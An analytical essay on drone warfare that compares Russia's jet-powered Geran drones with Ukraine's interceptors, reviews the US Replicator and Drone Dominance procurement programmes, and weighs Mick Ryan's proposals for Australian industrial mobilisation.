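Ukraine designed its interceptors for the Geran-2, the Russian version of the propeller-driven Shahed-136. Geran-2s flew low to hide from radar or high to draw expensive missiles. From around 2024, according to Tollast, Ukrainian engineers adapted racing drones with powerful electric motors. Guided by radar, these could hit a Geran-2 above three kilometres, except in bad weather. Russia responded by adding rear-facing cameras, new radio links and armour, and by making the Geran-2s dive steeply at up to 400 kilometres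 per hour. The interceptors improved enough to hit some of the diving drones.

Russia then turned to jet-powered drones. In early 2025, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw that Russia was about to jump several cycles ahead, but most Ukrainian effort still went into stopping propeller drones. By June 2026, Kirichenko was reporting in *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones* that Russia had introduced a new generation of jet drones to counter the interceptors. Pahulych, in *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones*, describes Russia using them to paralyse Ukraine's energy and transport networks.

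Aris (2026), in *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors*, quoted a Ukrainian air force spokesman in July as saying that the jet-powered drones reached 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, and one new model 750. Ukrainian interceptors reached about 300. Machine-gun teams could do little either, and the spokesman said that Ukraine needed anti-aircraft systems or missiles fired from aircraft, which brought back the old dilemma over the cost of defence for these targets.

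The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) shows how quickly Russia made the change. Ukraine shot down 2,722 propeller-driven Shaheds and 1,935 jet-powered ones that month. The ministry put the jets' speed at about 400 kilometres per hour, well below the spokesman's figure. Speed probably varies with the model and stage of flight, and an interceptor that can catch one jet drone may be too slow for another.

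Ukraine has since reversed much of the fall in its interception rate. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, puts the rate for jet drones at 50 to 60 per cent in the summer, 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the week of 22 to 28 November. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones that week, and 255 escaped interception. At the summer rate, between 450 and 563 would have escaped. Single raids are a poor guide to the trend. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported the 84 per cent record on 1 October, but the average for that month was 66 per cent.

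Jets still make up most of the drones that Ukraine fails to stop. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets. It neutralised 91 per cent of the slower drones and failed to stop only about 70.

If those rates held, 23 per cent of jet drones and 9 per cent of propeller drones would get through. Assuming both do the same damage on arrival, a jet drone would be the better purchase for Russia as long as it cost less than about two and a half times as much as a propeller drone. If a propeller-driven Shahed costs $35,000, the break-even price for a jet drone would be about $88,000. At the summer interception rates, it would have been over $150,000. Ukraine's progress has therefore made jet drones worse value for Russia, though they may still be a good purchase.

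The recovery may also have been expensive. The overall rate doesn't separate kills by weapon, and Ryan reported in November that air force aircraft were filling the gap while Ukraine developed faster interceptors. Muchitsch treats the improvement as a success for Ukraine's defence industry. If much of the improvement came from fighter jets and missiles, Ukraine was stopping more drones at a worse cost-exchange ratio.

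### Fast changes and slow ones

Tollast qualifies ideas close to Ryan's. He says the war's defining lessons are arguably quick delivery, constant revision and "fast following", or copying proven innovations, which Ryan recommends. He doesn't think Ukraine's approach has failed, but he argues that the jet drones came from a years-long military-industrial strategy and that speed ultimately depends on "sovereign engineering capability".

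Russia's development time for jet drones supports Ryan. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia went from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month in about two and a half years.

Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera take nearly the opposite view of the Geran programme in *From Shahed to Geran*, a September brief from CSIS (2026). They attribute its success to how fast Russia learns. Factories work on competing designs in parallel, engineers test improvised changes in combat, and the factories adopt the successful ones within weeks.

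Both accounts can be right about different parts of the drone. Russia can replace a camera or a radio modem in weeks because it can buy the parts commercially. Mass-producing a small jet engine takes much longer. An expert quoted by The Kyiv Independent called the engine the main critical component of a cheap Russian jet missile. Quick revisions can improve a design until its engine becomes the limit. After that, the side that began work on a better engine years earlier has the advantage.

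The word "sovereign" is harder to defend. According to UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia's Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade*, the Gerans first used engines from the Chinese firm Telefly, and the version Russia now makes still relies on Chinese parts. Meduza's *Russia's new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) cites experts who call the whole programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components. Russia seems to have needed patience and a reliable foreign supplier more than complete independence.

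The 2025 warning gave Ukraine early information about jet drones, but Ukraine was slow to act on it. This also complicates Ryan's June argument, which presented Ukraine's response to drones as "a masterclass in structured learning under fire".

### Ryan's assessment in November 2026

After visiting Kyiv, Ryan reported that the people he met believed Russia had the advantage in strategic strike, meaning long-range attacks on cities, industry and infrastructure. Some thought Russia was modernising its weapons faster than Ukraine and its partners could respond. He called this an "adaptation gap" and expected it to widen if the United States reduced its support. He also asked whether the gap showed the limits of Ukraine's ability to adapt.

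He has therefore changed his account of who is ahead. When he discusses the jet drones, he neither repeats nor withdraws his June claim about inverted economics, and he calls faster interceptors "an urgent development task". The June claim still holds for propeller-driven Shaheds, but as a general statement about defence against drones it was out of date within weeks of publication.

His explanation of the gap has also moved closer to Tollast's. In June he blamed the West's failure on a lack of will. In November he wrote that Ukraine has the research and manufacturing capacity it needs for air defence, but has to wait for components from abroad and struggles to find the money. Ukraine is also trying to destroy Russian weapons before launch by attacking the factories that make missiles, drones and their parts. In *Operation Whale, Russia's Terror Campaign Against Ukrainian Cities and Fakes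 Abound*, Ryan (2026) reported a strike on a Russian explosives plant in early December. He had warned in November that such attacks would take time to have an effect because Russia's strike industry is so large.

Ukrainian manufacturers are also building jet-powered interceptors. Aris cites the air force's deputy commander as saying that some already reach 700 kilometres per hour. That is fast enough to catch most of the Russian jets. But these interceptors need jet engines too, and are unlikely to cost as little as the $1,000 to $5,000 drones on which Ryan based his claim.

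## Industrial mobilisation and the Replicator programme

Armies use up small drones much as they use up shells. An FPV drone is lost when it hits its target or when it loses its signal and crashes, so a unit's strength next month depends on what the factories send it. Hinote and Ryan concluded in February 2024 that when each side can lose thousands of drones a week, buying them quickly is "as crucial as mobilization of industry". Industrial mobilisation means preparing and expanding a country's industry to make and replace military equipment at wartime rates.

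Ryan still held this view in his June 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute. He wrote that buying the most advanced drone matters less than how many a country can make, how fast it can make them and update their software, and whether its forces can fit them into their plans.

### Ukraine's output

Hinote and Ryan used a 2023 RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That figure is far too low for the present. Estimates of Ukrainian production in 2026 range from about five million to eight million drones a year, or roughly 420,000 to 670,000 a month. If Ukraine received that many and lost only 10,000 a month, it would soon have millions in storage.

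The 2026 estimates probably differ because some measure capacity, which is what factories could build with enough money and parts, while others measure output, which is what they deliver. Some totals may also cover only FPV drones. Ryan reported in November that shortages of money and foreign components had kept output below capacity in air defence. Eight million may therefore be closer to Ukrainian industry's capacity, and five million to what it will deliver.

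Ukraine had built 100,000 interceptor drones by early 2026, Ryan writes in the Lowy paper, and the daily supply had since reached 1,500. At that rate, Ukraine would receive another 100,000 in 67 days. Russia was launching nearly 300 Shaheds a day in November, so if the supply has held up, Ukraine is getting about five interceptors for each Shahed. Yet more than 300 Russian drones got through in the last full week of that month. The more serious shortages are probably of crews, radars and interceptors that can catch a jet, and building more of the existing models would not fix them.

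### What Replicator delivered

The United States tried to create its own supply of cheap drones through Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 and promised several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

Six months later, Hinote and Ryan called Replicator "entirely consistent with insights from Ukraine". They also warned that it could not be a "stovepiped acquisition initiative", meaning a purchase cut off from the people who write doctrine, organise units and train them. They wanted a small team of military, civilian, scientific and commercial staff to work alongside the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The team would work out how forces would use the drones and plan careers for their operators.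 Ryan's known verdict on Replicator came at that time, 18 months before the programme's deadline.

Replicator chose its weapons quickly. Hicks and Sherman explain in *Move Fast and Scale* that several headquarters normally check in turn that a weapon meets a real need, and that identifying needs and choosing weapons can take one to two years. Replicator's staff instead brought the headquarters together on a secure call. Meanwhile, other officials studied how many drones each factory could make and looked for money to pay for them. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after she announced the programme.

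Building them took much longer. By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). T.S. Allen, who had recently left as director of the programme's first part, also spoke of hundreds at the Brookings panel *Replicator and Beyond* (August 2025). The exact number is classified. Allen said that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left, which he counted as a success. But the Pentagon had promised to field thousands by August 2025, and it missed that target.

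Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on what went wrong with Replicator. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. A few were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could control large numbers of different drones.

Some of this risk was deliberate. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Brookings panel that the programme combined weapons ready for larger production with bets on new firms that might not deliver in time. The Switchblade 600, a munition that circles until it finds a target, was in the first group. As she remembered it, the manufacturer was still producing the weapon in single digits.

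Allen argued that Replicator's most important results would be at sea, where it had helped the US Navy buy uncrewed boats from new suppliers. He expected the navy to have probably the world's largest fleet of them by the late 2020s. Such a fleet would suit the Pacific better than short-range quadcopters, but the forecast comes from someone who ran the programme. For land forces, Allen thought the military probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

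### The programmes that followed

The Pentagon broke up Replicator as the programme's deadline passed. In September 2024 the Pentagon had added a second part, for defence against small drones. In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, moved that part's resources to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that by November it had transferred the whole Replicator portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, within US Special Operations Command.

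The Congressional Research Service's updated *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced its first counter-drone purchase under Replicator on 11 January 2026. Ryan claimed in June that Western institutions watched Ukraine's interceptors and "did not act" before the Pentagon's inquiry in March 2026. The Pentagon was already buying defences against drones before that inquiry, but it took more than 15 months to go from announcing the effort to making a first purchase, which supports Ryan's complaint about speed more than his claim that nothing happened.

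The Pentagon now buys small drones in bulk mainly through the Drone Dominance Program. Companies bring their drones to a trial called a Gauntlet, military operators fly them, and the Pentagon orders from the firms that do best. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first trial and planned to buy about 60,000 after the second, whose winners it announced in September. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027. The drones are also getting better. Only 24 per cent flew 10 kilometres in the first trial, while all 11 models that operators tested at long distance in the second reached 15 kilometres.

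These orders are far larger than anything Replicator fielded, although Replicator also bought bigger and more complex systems. The orders are still small compared with Ukraine's output. At the production rates estimated for 2026, Ukrainian factories would make 200,000 drones in 9 to 15 days.

Hegseth announced a further change on 30 September 2026, a command that will bring together the buying of drones and their use in operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until it opens, a team called Project Agincourt will connect operators with companies and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. Each military department will also create new job categories so that people can make a career in autonomous warfare. A few days earlier, the navy had set up its own centre to work out how to use uncrewed systems (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development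 center in Virginia*).

Congress has not yet funded much of this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth wants the $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The command's start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill, and Myers (2026) reported in late October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the bill's passage was in doubt. The idea of a command has some support in Congress, however. In June a Senate committee included a similar command, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defence bill, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

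### The 2024 warning in hindsight

Replicator was less isolated than Hinote and Ryan had feared. Kumar said the armed services led the purchases, regional commanders worked out how to use the drones, and the Pentagon's research office ran the testing. But the trouble with control software and with fitting the drones into existing command structures was close to what Hinote and Ryan had warned about. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed the number of operators, their training and the organisation of drone units as open questions for Congress.

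Allen described an army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and later found that those supplied by Replicator were among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing. The work of integrating the drones began once they were delivered, which was probably unavoidable with such new equipment.

Hinote and Ryan were right that the drones would be hard to use, but they said less about the difficulty of making them on time. Their warning doesn't explain why the Pentagon missed its target, because better doctrine would not have finished an incomplete design or sped up a slow factory.

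Hegseth's command would answer much of their objection, since it combines buying, operations and careers. But the Pentagon does not aim to open the command until 1 October 2027, and by then it hopes to have most or all of its 200,000 drones. The new job categories and the navy's centre may help in the meantime, though the equipment is again likely to arrive before the organisation that is supposed to decide how to use it.

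### Ryan's proposals for industry

In 2024 Hinote and Ryan proposed that the Pentagon buy drone designs separately from their manufacture. The Pentagon usually signs one contract for large deliveries of a finished system, which favours big firms because a small company with a better drone seldom has the factory to build thousands. Under the proposal, the government would choose the best design and let manufacturers compete to build it.

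Having one company design a drone and another manufacture it would work better for a model that stays the same for a year than for one that changes every fortnight. Each revision has to pass between the companies, and the manufacturer may want a new price. The Drone Dominance Program avoids this problem by ordering from the firms that enter the trials, but it then depends on their ability to expand.

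A government that owns a design can also share it. Hinote and Ryan wanted allied factories to build the same drones under an arrangement like AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Allied forces could then use one another's drones, and production could continue if an enemy cut off one country's factories. Ryan notes in the Lowy paper that several countries already make drones and interceptors jointly with Ukraine. Extra factories offer less protection if they all depend on the same imported motor.

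The two men also wanted the Pentagon to stop issuing fixed specifications for drones. No office can keep track of every new design, so a specification may be out of date before anyone meets it. Officials would instead describe a military problem in detail, such as sinking landing craft from an island with no airfield. Companies would propose solutions and explain the drawbacks of each, such as shorter range, greater weight or harder manufacture. The Pentagon would need to test the proposals, since companies have a reason to play down the drawbacks. The second Gauntlet took a similar approach, setting two broad tasks, deep strike and close-quarters battle.

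In 2026, Ryan proposed that Australia create emergency purchasing routes for urgent needs, accepting more technical risk in return for earlier delivery. The government would set clear priorities, companies would be free to experiment and fail, and users would give feedback directly to developers. Ukraine made a similar change in March 2023, when it cut the paperwork for companies bidding to supply drones.

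During the Iraq war, the Pentagon rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to its troops by using proven technology and keeping requirements to a minimum, but such speed is hard to make routine. Hicks and Sherman quote a former manager of that programme, who thought few others could count on such steady support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget".

Ryan would also offer tax incentives for investment in Australian drone manufacturing. These would make factories cheaper to build but would be worth little to a company without customers. The orders would have to come from something like the drone and counter-drone units he wants in every service.

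He also wants an Australian version of Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation that has connected hundreds of defence companies with procurement officials and front-line users. This helps new equipment reach units quickly. Australia could copy the organisation, but Australia has no front line where a company can find out within days whether a change worked. Testing against current Russian jamming, with Ukrainian help, would be the nearest substitute. In 2025, Ukraine's ambassador offered to share battlefield data and warned that technology from three years earlier was already obsolete.

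### Fast following and LUCAS

In the introduction to his October 2026 report for CSIS, Ryan argues that Western militaries have spent heavily on innovation units and experiments, but few have built a deliberate system for fast following, or copying proven innovations.

Ryan opens with LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed-136. Russia began using the Shahed against Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and the United States had a squadron of the copies in the Middle East by November 2025. Within days of the first American strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iranian Shaheds were hitting Gulf cities and American bases. Ryan writes that more than 200 Ukrainian specialists then went to the region to help shoot them down.

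Copying a weapon can also be slow. About three years passed between Russia's first use of the Shahed in Ukraine and the deployment of the American squadron, whereas CSIS, in its online description of Ryan's report, says that lessons spread "in a matter of weeks". LUCAS is a copy of the propeller-driven Shahed, and by late 2026 Ukraine was stopping about nine in ten of those and Russia was switching to jets. The propeller-driven model's vulnerability matters less against an enemy without Ukraine's defences. But a military that copies a weapon still has to be able to manufacture it and develop the next version, which is why Tollast strongly emphasises engineering capacity.

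Ryan's *A Strategic Learning Deficit* had already cited LUCAS in March as a sign of "some capacity for learning" in the US military. He thought the situation was much worse elsewhere, particularly in Australia.

### Australia's plans

Ryan called for industrial mobilisation in Australia well before the Iran war. During the 2025 election campaign, in *Whoever wins the election, stop the rot in Defence* (The Sydney Morning Herald), he asked for a plan to bring the country's people, resources, science and technology into an expanded defence effort if war came. He wanted the plan prepared in advance, partly because he thought this would help deter an attack. He also complained that Australia's missile-building programme had run for longer than the Pacific War without delivering a missile.

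A few months later, after Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases, he wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Ukrainian drone strikes show up Australia’s out-of-date defences* that Australian industry could mass-produce drones for a long war. He blamed a "zero-risk procurement policy" and air safety rules that kept units from experimenting, and he wanted purchasing decisions made at lower levels.

The government's National Defence Strategy of 16 April 2026 increases investment in uncrewed systems, missile defence and long-range weapons, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy*. Nuclear-powered submarines, which will not enter service until the 2030s, still dominate the spending. The government is therefore adding drones to its existing plan, whereas Ryan wants it to rethink the plan. He acknowledged in June that the new strategy partly corrected the 2024 version's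 neglect of Ukraine, but said that planners still saw uncrewed systems through "a pre-Ukraine mental model".

Other researchers support parts of his case. In a Hudson Institute study, Clark and Byrd propose an Australian force that would fit existing spending plans and rely largely on domestic manufacturing and assembly. Australia might first buy some uncrewed systems from allies, then switch to building them at home. They concede that their design is probably not exactly right. A mid-2026 Australian Army Research Centre paper, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, treats the speed of drone development in Ukraine as a lasting change that other countries must plan for.

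A panel at a Williams Foundation seminar in Canberra argued that Australia needs a different kind of drone. Its members said uncrewed aircraft flying alongside crewed ones should give the force more depth and staying power across a vast area of sea and air, and that Australia should not treat them as disposable. One panellist worked for Boeing, which makes such an aircraft and would benefit from this approach. But Australia does have to operate over long distances, and a factory set up for cheap quadcopters would not produce the aircraft the panel described.

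### Stockpiles, parts and money

A country that stockpiles drones early may be left with obsolete ones, but waiting is also risky because factories need time to expand. If a country lost 10,000 drones a month in a war, as Ukraine did in 2023, and its factories needed six months to start replacing them, it would have to begin with 60,000 in storage. At 400,000 a month, closer to Ukraine's current scale, it would need 2.4 million, and many could be obsolete before the war began. If the factories needed only two months, both stockpiles could be two-thirds smaller. This is a good reason to pay for production lines in peacetime, and to store slow-ageing parts such as motors separately from radios and software.

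Many of those parts come from China. Hicks and Sherman write that China's DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their components. Ukraine's mobilisation relied on this supply. Hinote and Ryan cite its prime minister as saying that Ukraine had bought over 60 per cent of DJI's worldwide output of one type of quadcopter. Australia could not count on that supply in a war with China. Ryan says that making drones at home "guarantee[s] supply in wartime", but this is true only if the motors, batteries and electronics also come from Australia or a dependable ally. The Pentagon has made some progress on sourcing. Officials described the drones in the second Gauntlet as cheaper than those in the first, with a supply chain more closely tied to American industry.

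Drone spending can also take money from other weapons. The Congressional Research Service noted that some observers worried Replicator would draw funds from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles for the Pacific. But Replicator was small. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in the 2025 financial year, and Kumar said its initial money came from programmes that were not going to spend their full budgets. Hegseth wants $50 billion, a hundred times as much, which unspent funds could not cover. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if Congress rejected a larger $350 billion defence package.

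Australia has less room for such cuts while the submarines take so much of its budget. In 2025, Ryan proposed a large increase in defence spending. That would ease the choice between submarines and drones, but only if voters agreed to pay for both.
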